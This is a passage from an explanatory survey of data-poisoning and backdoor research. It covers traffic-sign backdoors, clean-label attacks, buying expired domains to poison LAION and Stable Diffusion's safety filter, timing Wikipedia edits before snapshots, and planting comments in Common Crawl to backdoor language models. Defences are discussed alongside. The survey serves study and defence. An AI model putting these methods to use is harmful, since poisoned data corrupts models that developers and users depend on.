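With the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. The averages hide this drop, but a customer who checked each class separately might have questioned it.

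The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office. The network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a trigger added by software can also work as a physical object, but the test used only one photograph of one sign, and the researchers' own network rather than one in a car.

The backdoor also partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues took a network with a backdoor that made it misread any American sign bearing the trigger, kept its early layers, and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. For a network derived from one without the backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The researchers widened the gap by finding the neurons that responded to the trigger and multiplying their input weights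 by 20. Accuracy then fell to 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on signs with the trigger. This step changes the parameters directly, so an attacker who can only contribute data could not do it.

An outsider who contributes pictures would face other limits too. The trainer in this study could adjust the training settings when an attack failed, and used a large number of poisoned images in the MNIST attack. The study presented 10% as a low poisoning rate for a successful attack. Research after 2017 turned to using fewer poisoned images, less visible triggers and clean-label poisoning.

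### Feature collision: one poisoned picture

Feature collision, the clean-label method that makes a picture of a dog resemble a cat inside the network, comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. The attacker chooses a target picture $t$, which the finished model should misclassify, and a base picture $b$ from the class it should end up in. The poisoned picture $p$ is the solution to:

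$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \lVert g(x) - g(t) \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - b \rVert^2$$

Here $g(x)$ is the features of the input $x$, meaning the list of numbers that the network's last layer receives. The first term pulls the poisoned picture's features towards the target's, and the second keeps the poisoned picture looking like the base picture to a person. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker never alters the target, so the method would suit someone who cannot change what the camera records.

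Shafahi and colleagues began by attacking a network already trained on ImageNet. The victim retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each. Adding a single poisoned picture, about 0.06% of the training set, was enough to make the network misclassify a chosen test picture. They repeated the experiment with each of the 1,099 test pictures as the target and succeeded every time, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average.

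They also explain that this result is unusually good because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training pictures (1,801), so it could fit every picture exactly, including the poisoned one. Fitting the poisoned picture rotated the boundary between the classes by 23 degrees on average, which put the target on the wrong side along with the poison.

The same attack failed when the victim retrained every layer. In a test on CIFAR-10, a network trained with one poisoned frog image adjusted its early layers until the image's features resembled those of other frogs again, while the target airplane's features stayed close to those of other airplanes. Shafahi and colleagues overcame this by making 50 poisoned images from different base images and overlaying a copy of the target on each at 30% opacity. Poisoning 0.1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in this way made the network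 classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time.

Feature collision is also unreliable against an unknown network, where the poisoned picture's features may lie far from the target's. To address this, *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) proposes an attack called convex polytope, which uses several poisoned pictures whose features surround those of the target. If the last layer puts all these pictures in the frog class, it must also put any weighted average of their features there, so the target's features don't have to match those of any one poisoned picture. The attacker can also design the pictures against several networks at once.

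### Gradient matching: poisoning a network trained from scratch

Neither method was built for a victim who starts with random parameters and trains the whole network on the poisoned data. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) addresses this case. An attacker who wants a scanner to pass a particular suitcase could, in principle, add a picture of it to the training set with the label "safe". Training repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, so the network would learn to pass the suitcase. A checker would catch the false label, but the attacker can look for correctly labelled pictures that move the parameters in the same direction.

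The attacker starts with $P$ pictures from the desired class and adds a small change $\Delta_i$ to each, chosen to minimize:

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta) = 1 - \cos\Big(\nabla_w\, \ell(f_w(t),\, y_{\text{adv}}),\; \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_w\, \ell(f_w(x_i + \Delta_i),\, y_i)\Big)$$

These gradients are taken with respect to the parameters $w$ rather than the pixels. The first is computed on the target $t$ with the false label $y_{\text{adv}}$, and the second is the combined gradient of the poisoned pictures with their true labels $y_i$. The cosine measures the angle between the two, so $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

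This avoids most of the computation that makes poisoning large networks hard. The attacker needs one trained network and never retrains it, and the formula involves only the target and the poisoned pictures. But the directions match for the attacker's own parameters, and the victim's parameters take many other values during training. Geiping and colleagues measured the angle between the directions during a victim's training and found that the match, though imperfect, persisted to the end.

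On CIFAR-10, they poisoned 1% of the training images, changing pixels by at most 16 levels, and newly trained networks misclassified the target as intended 90% of the time. Feature collision succeeded 1.25% of the time under the same conditions. On ImageNet, changing 0.05% of the images by at most 8 levels succeeded 80% of the time, and preparing the images took less than four hours on a graphics processor. These averages are approximate because they come from ten targets, with eight networks trained for each on CIFAR-10.

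The attack was less successful against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains models on data its customers upload. Geiping and colleagues, who did not know what kind of network the service used, uploaded a copy of ImageNet in which they had changed 0.1% of the images by up to 32 levels. The false label was among the model's top five predictions in all five runs, but ranked first in only one.

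Searching for outliers detected the poisoned pictures little better than guessing, because their features were spread out like those of clean ones. This goes against Biggio and Roli's argument that effective poison must look unusual. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one example, helped, but reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

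### Rerunning the attacks under common conditions

By 2020 the published success rates were hard to compare because each attack used a different network, number of poisoned pictures and definition of a small change. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced four of the attacks in close to their original settings, then changed one condition at a time. The comparison was not entirely independent, since co-author Tom Goldstein had also co-written the feature-collision and gradient-matching papers.

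Two of the four were backdoors that used correctly labelled pictures. The clean-label backdoor alters each picture to make its ordinary features less useful to the network, then adds a visible patch. The hidden-trigger backdoor uses feature collision to imitate a picture with a patch, so the patch never appears in the training set. All figures are success rates on CIFAR-10, nearly all from 100 trials.

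| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard training methods | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| Victim uses ResNet-18, a common network | 4% | 88% (as original) | 80% | 18% |
| Pixels change by at most 8 levels | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Ready-made network trained on other images | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
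| Attacker does not know the network | 4% | 16% | 86% (as original) | 2% |
| Target picture mirrored | 7% | 40% | – | – |

The standard methods in the second row include data augmentation, in which developers randomly flip and crop the pictures during training so that training rarely uses exactly the same image twice. This may disrupt a finely tuned pattern of pixels. The row also includes switching the algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters from Adam to the more common stochastic gradient descent. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that stochastic gradient descent makes networks significantly harder to poison, but their figures are mixed. With augmentation and Adam, feature collision succeeded 42% of the time and convex polytope 37%. Switching to stochastic gradient descent raised feature collision's success rate to 51% and lowered convex polytope's to 12% (19% in another part of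 the paper).

Some of the original settings made the attacks look more effective than they were. In three of the four studies, the victim retrained a ready-made network on some of the pictures it had already learned from, which is not how people normally reuse a network. Some "clean" pictures were also visibly altered. One feature-collision example made a cat unrecognizable, and a human checker might well have removed it.

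Flipping the target image from left to right cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 7%. This result is relevant to road cameras because someone who wants a system to overlook their car does not know exactly which photograph the camera will take. However, flipping an image changes it more than a slightly different camera angle would.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested six attacks on the same task, allowing each to change a pixel by at most 8 levels. When the victim trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images (1%), five of the attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. The sixth, gradient matching, succeeded 26% of the time, averaged over three kinds of network. It worked 45% of the time on the kind the attacker used to prepare the images, but only 8% on the least similar kind. Geiping and colleagues ran the same test themselves and raised the average to 41%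 by preparing the images on all three kinds at once.

When the victim retrained only the last layer, Bullseye Polytope, a refinement of convex polytope, succeeded 85% of the time if the attacker had the victim's network and 8.5% of the time otherwise. The later attacks improved on earlier ones, but their success still depended heavily on the attacker's knowledge of the victim's network.

### How the dataset itself affects vulnerability

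The sum of weights in the three-pixel example suggests that pictures with more pixels are easier for an evasion attacker to exploit. Pan and Zufelt tested this by shrinking and enlarging the pictures in several collections. On MNIST and its clothing equivalent, Fashion-MNIST, half-size pictures were almost always the hardest to attack. On CIFAR-100 the original 32 × 32 pictures did best, probably because the 16 × 16 versions lacked details the network needed to tell the classes apart. On ImageNet the undefended networks did so badly at every size that no trend was visible.

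Simple defences can reverse the pattern. Compressing each picture as a JPEG before classifying it tends to remove small changes, and large pictures keep more of their useful detail. With this defence, larger pictures were generally safer against small changes, but their advantage shrank or vanished as the attacker's limit rose to 16 levels.

Contrast had a clearer effect. Networks trained on MNIST pictures with half the normal contrast were 7–8 percentage points less accurate than the others under attacks of at most 2 levels, and 33 points less accurate under one attack at 16 levels. This is partly because a fixed change is larger relative to the differences in brightness within a faint picture. Doubling the contrast usually helped, but it sometimes lowered accuracy against larger changes.

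There is less evidence on the effect of the number of classes and how well they are separated. Pan and Zufelt suggest that CIFAR-100 is harder to defend than CIFAR-10 because it has only 500 training pictures per class and many similar classes, such as seals and otters, but they did not vary these properties separately. When Shafahi and colleagues added a cat class to their dog and fish classes, their poisoning attack still succeeded on all 100 targets. A third class gives the last layer another 2,048 weights, which makes the poisoned picture easier to fit. A picture's position within its class also matters. Shafahi and colleagues' attack succeeded on 70% of the 50 airplanes that the network was least sure of, compared with 53% of random airplanes.

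Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by keeping the poisoning rate at 1% while growing the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the clean-label backdoor attack rose from 6% to 92%. The comparison between the attacks is rough because each kept its original settings, but the poisoning rate alone is clearly a poor measure of the danger.

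Stating a budget as a share of the whole dataset can also make it look smaller than it is. Gradient matching takes all its pictures from one class. ImageNet has about 1,200 pictures per class, so a budget of 0.05% of the dataset is about 600 pictures, or half of the class under attack. The 1% budget on CIFAR-10 is a tenth of a class. To see how much of a class one contributor might control, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted the sources of the first 100 results. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 pictures, depending on the class, so an attacker would probably need to control many websites to reach half a class.

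## LAION-400M and other image collections distributed as links

Some image collections consist only of links. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of 408 million web addresses, each with a caption. Anyone who wants to train a model on it has to download the pictures from the sites that host them, so an attacker can sometimes gain control of many pictures by buying the sites.

LAION, the German non-profit that published the list, took the addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The captions are descriptions that site owners attached to their pictures. LAION kept only the pairs that matched according to CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits a picture. Publishing the pictures themselves would have raised copyright and privacy problems and required a lot of storage. The pictures in LAION-5B, a later list of about five billion pairs, take up several hundred terabytes.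 Older collections of celebrity faces, such as PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face, are also lists of links, with a person's name in place of the caption.

### Buying expired domains

If a website owner doesn't renew a domain name, anyone can register it and serve any file from the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how to use this against link-based collections. They called the attack split-view poisoning because the people who compile the list and the people who download from it see different pictures at the same address.

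The attacker cannot edit the captions or add links. However, the list is public, so they can search it for captions that contain a particular word and buy the domains that host those pictures. (Someone who ran a website before the list was compiled could also choose the captions, and Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, study attacks of that kind.)

To find out how many pictures were hosted on domains for sale, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten collections in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable only if a registrar also offered it for sale. They excluded domains held by speculators, then ranked the rest by the number of pictures per dollar.

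| Collection | Released | Links (millions) | Pictures on expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
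| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

In LAION-400M, 0.05% is about 200,000 pictures. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the collection, about 41,000 pictures, for $60 a year. The old face collections had the largest share of expired links, but new collections were exposed too. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its pictures were on domains that anyone could buy, because compiling the list had taken nearly a year.

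Buying a domain lets an attacker poison a collection only if people are still downloading the pictures. To measure how often they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each collection, the three that hosted the most pictures and three at random, and logged the requests. The domains received about 15 million requests a month, many from search engines and other crawlers. The researchers counted an IP address as downloading a collection only if it requested at least 90% of that collection's pictures on their domains, and if these made up at least half of its requests. For CC3M, 64 of 2,401 addresses a month met this strict standard. By the same standard, the researchers could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. They did not poison any, because their server returned an error message instead of a picture.

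### Changing what CLIP sees

Developers use collections like these to train CLIP and other image-text models. CLIP converts a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$ and a text $c$ into another list $h(c)$. Training makes the two lists similar when the picture and text belong together. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with every possible label and picks the closest:

$$\hat{c}(x) = \arg\max_{c} \; \cos\big(g(x),\, h(c)\big)$$

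If a thousand captions containing "apple" all link to the same picture of a bicycle, training moves the numbers that represent that picture closer to those that represent "apple".

Carlini and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make a model mislabel chosen pictures by buying domains that host images in LAION-400M. They paired each of ten labels with an unrelated picture. For each pair, they found 1,000 pictures that had the label in their captions and were hosted on domains available to buy. In their own copy of the collection, they replaced all 1,000 with the unrelated picture. Each attack changed 0.00025% of the collection, and the domains for all ten would have cost at most $1,000. A CLIP model trained on the altered collection gave six of the ten pictures the intended wrong label.

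A second test targeted the safety filter distributed with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator. The filter blocks a picture if the numbers CLIP assigns to it are close enough to those for certain unsafe concepts. The researchers chose captions that LAION had marked as unsafe and again replaced 1,000 pictures with a single harmless one. They report a success rate above 90% in the main text and 90%, or nine of ten pictures, in the appendix.

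Earlier work poisoned image-text models trained on 3 million pictures and let the attacker write the captions. The new result is for a collection more than 100 times larger and an attacker who cannot change the captions. The researchers put all 20 attacks in a single training run because training CLIP is expensive, so the success rates could be quite different in another run. They also tested the model on the same pictures they had planted, so a different photograph of the same bicycle might not have been misclassified.

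### The search for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already carried out this attack by looking for domains that had both a new owner and changed pictures. They had the original files for CC3M, so they compared the old and new pictures for visual similarity on every domain with more than ten pictures. They found one domain that met both conditions, which a speculator had bought and which answered every request with an advertisement.

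Researchers compared the pictures in LAION-400M at its release in November 2021 with two later downloads. About 175 million had changed by April 2022 and 183 million by August. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, and found none that looked malicious. Many still belonged to the original owner or were for sale.

This is fairly weak evidence that no attack took place. More than 4 million domains hosted at least one changed picture, so someone who bought two or three of those domains could easily have escaped notice. The comparison also ended before the paper publicized the method.

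### Why file hashes are not a complete fix

The standard defence is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one pixel gives a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make another picture with the same code. The maintainer publishes a hash for each picture, and the downloader discards any file whose hash does not match. This stops split-view poisoning as long as the maintainer calculated the hashes before the attacker took over the domain.

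Before publishing, Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten collections. CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B (the first three rows of the table) now come with hashes. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the download tool that accounted for about three quarters of the requests they logged, an option to check the hashes.

Websites often resize, crop or re-save their pictures, which changes the hash even though the picture looks the same. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Rejecting every picture whose hash has changed would therefore discard most of those still available. COYO-700M has perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, but an attacker can alter a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

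Hashes also have no effect unless people check them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each collection, Carlini and colleagues found only one that verified them. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional because many users would rather have a more accurate model than a more secure one. A conference reviewer of their paper objected that the attack works only where standard protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues agreed, but replied that every large collection of the past decade lacked it, including three published after their paper first appeared.

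### Link lists in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use image collections distributed as links. LAION withdrew LAION-5B after links to suspected child sexual abuse material were found in it, then released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed. The cleaned version still lists about 5.5 billion pairs, and *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes a new training set built from it. *Theia* (2026) describes downloading 100,000 pictures from Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs also distributed as links. The download software replaces dead links with others from the list and checks that each file is complete, but a complete file from a new domain owner would pass that check.

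Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) report the most recent figures on dead links in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*. By April 2026 they had used img2dataset to try 372 million of the 941 million links in another collection, DataComp. About 76% returned a file, and 2.9%, or 10.9 million links, failed because the domain name was unknown. That is a larger share than Carlini and colleagues found on expired domains in any of the LAION lists in 2022, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a single failed lookup may be temporary and an unknown name is not necessarily for sale. Still, this kind of collection clearly continues to lose domains.

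Some publishers avoid the problem by storing the pictures themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this partly because other people can change what an open-web link leads to. Storing the pictures is easier for a public-domain collection than for a copy of the whole web, because public-domain pictures raise fewer copyright problems.

Replacing the captions may also protect against this attack, although that is not its purpose. According to Oh and colleagues, developers of text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions, now routinely replace web captions with captions written by another model. A picture of a bicycle downloaded from an "apple" address would then probably get a caption about a bicycle, and the attack would fail. New captions offer less protection if the picture itself has been designed to mislead models.

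### Nightshade: poisoning one word

Nightshade is a tool that artists can use to alter their pictures before posting them online. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Nightshade* to deter companies from collecting pictures for training despite the owners' objections. A text-to-image model that trains on enough altered pictures of dogs will generate something else, such as cats, when a user asks for a dog.

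The attack works because even a huge collection contains relatively few examples of most things, and the attacker has to outweigh only the clean pictures associated with one word. In LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B with 600 million image-caption pairs, "dog" appears in about 0.1% of captions and "dragon" in 0.049%.

Shan and colleagues first tried pairing pictures of cats with captions about dogs. On models that had already been trained, 750 such pairs disrupted the response to the chosen word about 85% of the time. But a filter that measured how well each picture matched its caption caught 89% of the false pairs and also flagged 10% of clean ones. A similar filter might catch many of the pictures planted through expired domains, since those do not match their captions either.

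Nightshade gets around this filter by altering a real picture of a dog. The attacker chooses captions closely related to "dog" and takes the matching photographs. They then ask an image generator for "a photo of a cat" to produce typical cat pictures, known as anchors. Finally, they change each dog photograph $x_t$ by an amount $\delta$ that minimises:

$$\lVert F(x_t + \delta) - F(x^a) \rVert_2^2 \; + \; \alpha \cdot \max\big(\lVert \delta \rVert_{\text{LPIPS}} - p,\; 0\big)$$

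Here $F$ is the part of a text-to-image model that converts a picture into numbers, and $x^a$ is an anchor. The first term brings the numbers for the dog picture close to those for a cat. The second term penalises, with strength $\alpha$, any change above the limit $p$, as measured by LPIPS, which estimates how visible a change is to people. This is close to feature collision, but it aims to change what the model generates for a word rather than how it classifies one picture. Because the anchors are all typical cats, the altered pictures push the model in the same direction, whereas ordinary dog photographs vary widely. Altering one picture took 94 seconds on a graphics processor.

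The researchers tested the attack on four models. They trained one from scratch on a million pairs and updated three existing models, including Stable Diffusion XL, with 100,000 new pairs each. With 50 altered pictures, 70–80% of the models' outputs no longer showed what the user had asked for, compared with less than 8% for clean models. On Stable Diffusion XL, the failure rate rose to 85% with 100 altered pictures and 96% with 200. The attack also affected closely related words, so a user couldn't get around it by asking for a "puppy" instead of a "dog". After an attack with 100 pictures, the failure rate was 76% for the nearest words and 5% for distant ones.

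The small number of pictures is somewhat misleading. If "dog" appears in 0.1% of captions, an update of 100,000 pairs would contain about 100 clean captions with the word, so 100 altered pictures would match them in number. In the model trained from scratch, the attacker needed altered pictures equal to about 2% of the clean data related to the word. If that proportion held for a model trained on all of LAION-Aesthetic, where about 624,000 pictures relate to "dragon", an attack on that word would take around 12,500 altered pictures. Most individual artists could not supply that many, though a large group might.

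Shan and colleagues also found that attacking 250 words at once, with 100 pictures each, made Stable Diffusion XL worse at generating everything. But that attack uses 25,000 altered pictures, which would make up a fifth of the new data if added to 100,000 clean pairs.

### Removing the alterations

In the original tests, Nightshade remained effective against several defences. The filter that had caught 89% of false pairs caught only 47% of Nightshade's pictures, and replacing every caption with one written by another model lowered the attack's success rate by less than 6%. Later studies have reported much less favourable results for protective tools like Nightshade.

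Nightshade's developers had earlier released a narrower tool, Glaze, which alters an artist's pictures to stop anyone who adapts a model to 10 or 20 of them from copying the artist's style. *Glaze* (2023) warned that the tool was not a permanent solution and that future attacks might defeat it. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) found that adding random noise to a protected picture and then enlarging it with an AI tool allowed almost perfect imitation, including against version 2.0 of Glaze. The Glaze team responded with version 2.1, which it said was more resistant, and pointed out that this method lowers the quality of the picture, according to *GLEAN* (2024).

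Anyone can download the protection tools, so Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, ran them on their own pictures and trained a network to recognise the patterns the tools added. The network reconstructs the pattern in a new picture, and subtracting it gives a cleaned version. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no unaltered ones. A developer could use it to clean the altered pictures or leave them out of the training set. Leaving them out would still give an artist who objects to training what they wanted, but it would remove the threat of damage to the model.

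Developers can also make the model less sensitive. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) changed the part of the model that converts pictures into numbers so that small alterations had less effect. This weakened Nightshade in a test on 10,000 LAION-Aesthetic pictures. Developers have the advantage of responding after the artist has released a picture, because the artist cannot update copies that someone has already made.

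People had nevertheless downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times by 2025, according to the University of Cambridge. But download counts don't measure how many altered pictures ended up in a training set. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,312 actions against AI that people discussed or reported in Reddit communities devoted to arguments about AI. Altering pictures to protect them was common, but only 4.6% of the actions involved data poisoning.

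## Wikipedia and Common Crawl: how planted text gets into a corpus

Developers usually train language models on stored copies of text, so buying a domain after the copy is made doesn't change the training data. An attacker's text must be online when the copy is made, in a place the copying software will find, and in a form that survives cleaning. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of all its articles. Common Crawl, the archive from which LAION took its links, stores web pages of every kind. Developers run these pages through a curation pipeline, which extracts the text, filters out low-quality pages and removes duplicates.

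The balance between these two sources has changed. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model from Google. In Dolma 3, a much newer public corpus, Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents and Common Crawl supplies 97%.

### Editing Wikipedia just before the snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but other editors undo about half of the bad edits within five minutes. Carlini and colleagues describe an attack they call frontrunning, in which someone makes a malicious edit just before the snapshot software visits the article, so that editors don't have time to undo it first. Editors then repair the live page, but the bad version stays in the snapshot and in every corpus built from it.

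The attacker needs to know when the visit will happen. English Wikipedia starts a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, and copying everything takes nearly a day. The software sorts the articles by their ID numbers, splits them into blocks and works through all the blocks in parallel, at a steady pace that hardly changes from one snapshot to the next. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, publishes the starting time. An article that the software reached ten hours into the last snapshot will therefore come up about ten hours into the next one:

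$$\hat{t}_i = t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ and $t_{0,\text{prev}}$ are the start times of the new and previous snapshots, $t_{i,\text{prev}}$ is the time of the previous visit to article $i$, and $\hat{t}_i$ is the predicted time of the next visit.

Wikipedia does not publish the time of each visit, but anyone can estimate it from the public list of edits. If the last snapshot includes an edit made at 9:50 to an article slightly earlier in the same block, the software must have reached that article, and therefore the target article, after 9:50. If the snapshot lacks an edit made at 10:20 to an article slightly later in the block, the software reached the target before 10:20. Carlini and colleagues drew a straight line through these intervals to estimate the time of each visit, with an average error of at most 27 minutes. Their predictions for the following snapshot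 were mostly within another 30 minutes.

### The estimate of 6.5%

To measure how long bad edits last, the researchers searched editors' comments on 18 months of English Wikipedia edits for words such as "revert". They assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after that edit, which suggests that an attacker who can time an edit to within an hour would often succeed.

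They then calculated a more cautious figure. An attack can fail because the edit comes too late, after the visit, or too early, so that editors remove it before the visit. The attacker can shift every edit by the same amount $a$ to balance the two risks. The share of edits that reach the snapshot is at least:

$$\mathcal{A}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1 - p_{\text{rev}}\big(\hat{t}_i + a;\; t_i^{\text{high}}\big)\Big)\cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{t}_i + a \le t_i^{\text{low}}\big]$$

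$N$ is the number of articles, and $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and $t_i^{\text{high}}$ are the earliest and latest times the visit could have happened. The term $p_{\text{rev}}$ is the probability that editors revert the edit before $t_i^{\text{high}}$. The last factor is 1 if the attacker makes the edit by $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and 0 otherwise.

The calculation assumes the worst case for the attacker at both ends of the range of possible visit times. If the visit happened some time between 9:50 and 10:20, an edit made at 10:00 counts as a failure, even though the software may not have arrived until 10:15. An edit made at 9:40 counts as a success only if it would have lasted until 10:20. With the best choice of $a$, the result was 6.5%.

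This estimate is best read as the average chance that one well-timed edit gets into the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues also describe it as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, but they acknowledge that editing limits and IP address bans would probably stop anyone who tried to edit every article. An attacker interested in a few articles, however, could try several times on each. The researchers made no edits, for ethical reasons, so the estimate comes entirely from past records, which omit malicious edits that nobody reverted.

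The same calculation for 35 other languages gave results from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the visits more predictable. Developers of models for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia because they have less other text.

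### Shuffling or delaying the snapshot

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences to Wikimedia, whose researchers acknowledged the problem. The first is to visit articles in random order, so that an attacker cannot predict when a particular article will be visited. Bad edits last 2.5 hours on average, a figure raised by the few that go unnoticed for a long time. Carlini and colleagues estimate that spreading the visits randomly over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles, because an edit would be live at the right moment only about 10% of the time. The remaining 10.5% cannot be compared with the 6.5% for the undefended snapshot to measure how much the defence helps, because the 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate.

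The second defence is to copy each article, wait, and apply any corrections that trusted editors make during the wait before releasing the snapshot. Editors revert about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day wait would cut the surviving vandalism to a fifth. Neither defence does much against plausible false statements or bad edits to articles that few people watch.

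### Comments on ordinary web pages

Common Crawl is harder to protect than Wikipedia because it has no editors to correct a page and no trusted original to compare the page with. It is also harder to attack deliberately, because an outsider cannot tell which pages will end up in a corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, examines an attacker who gets around this by using software that controls a web browser to leave comments on a very large number of other people's sites.

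The researchers estimated how many of these comments would reach a training corpus by multiplying the probabilities of passing each stage:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page takes comments}) \times P(\text{text extracted}) \times P(\text{page kept})$$

For the first stage, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl for signs of comment software and found it on 3.4%. For the second, they replaced real comments in the stored pages with planted questions and answers about 37 words long. They then ran the program that Dolma 3's developers use to extract a page's main text, and it kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Next, they applied Dolma 3's filters, which kept 5.5% of the pages. The table shows the results of each stage for a million crawled pages.

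| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page takes comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page is in English | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The product is about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

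At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus, which was enough to plant a backdoor in one set of experiments, would have to try about 190,000 pages. Because 96.6% of pages have nowhere to comment, the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. Choosing English pages would reduce that number further, since the language filter removes more than half of the pages that reach it.

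Other assumptions in the estimate favour the attacker. The 3.4% includes every page with comment software, but only 23% of such pages let people post without an account, according to a separate count of 372,883. An attacker who used only those would have to search about 820,000 pages to find 6,300 places to post. Graf and colleagues also posted nothing on real websites. They posted comments automatically on test copies of WordPress, the publishing software behind 85% of the pages with comments, but a live site may have a spam filter or a moderator who deletes the comment before the crawler arrives.

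The paper compares 0.13% of Common Crawl with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3 to show that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia contains. To do this, an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows it. The Common Crawl figure is also a share of pages before filtering, while the Wikipedia figure is a share of the documents left afterwards.

### What the filters catch

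Whether a page passed the filters depended on the rest of the page rather than on the comment. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. A language model repeatedly rewrote the comments using feedback on which ones had passed, but this did not significantly improve their chances of passing.

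Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text in a cleaner style. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of planted text. A claim that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2%, and instructions repeated word for word in 1.0%. Harmful answers meant to appear after a trigger survived in 70% of cases, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Rewriting removes most backdoors that depend on a strange string of letters but leaves ordinary-looking propaganda largely intact.

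Buying advertisements does not plant text in Common Crawl, even though anyone can pay to have text shown on thousands of sites. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, without running the scripts that fetch the advertisements. Of more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none held a text advertisement. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, which runs the scripts, most of the advertisements appeared, but inside separate frames whose contents cannot be read from the surrounding page. A few slots did contain readable text, but all of it was stray code or links that Google had generated to fill an empty space.

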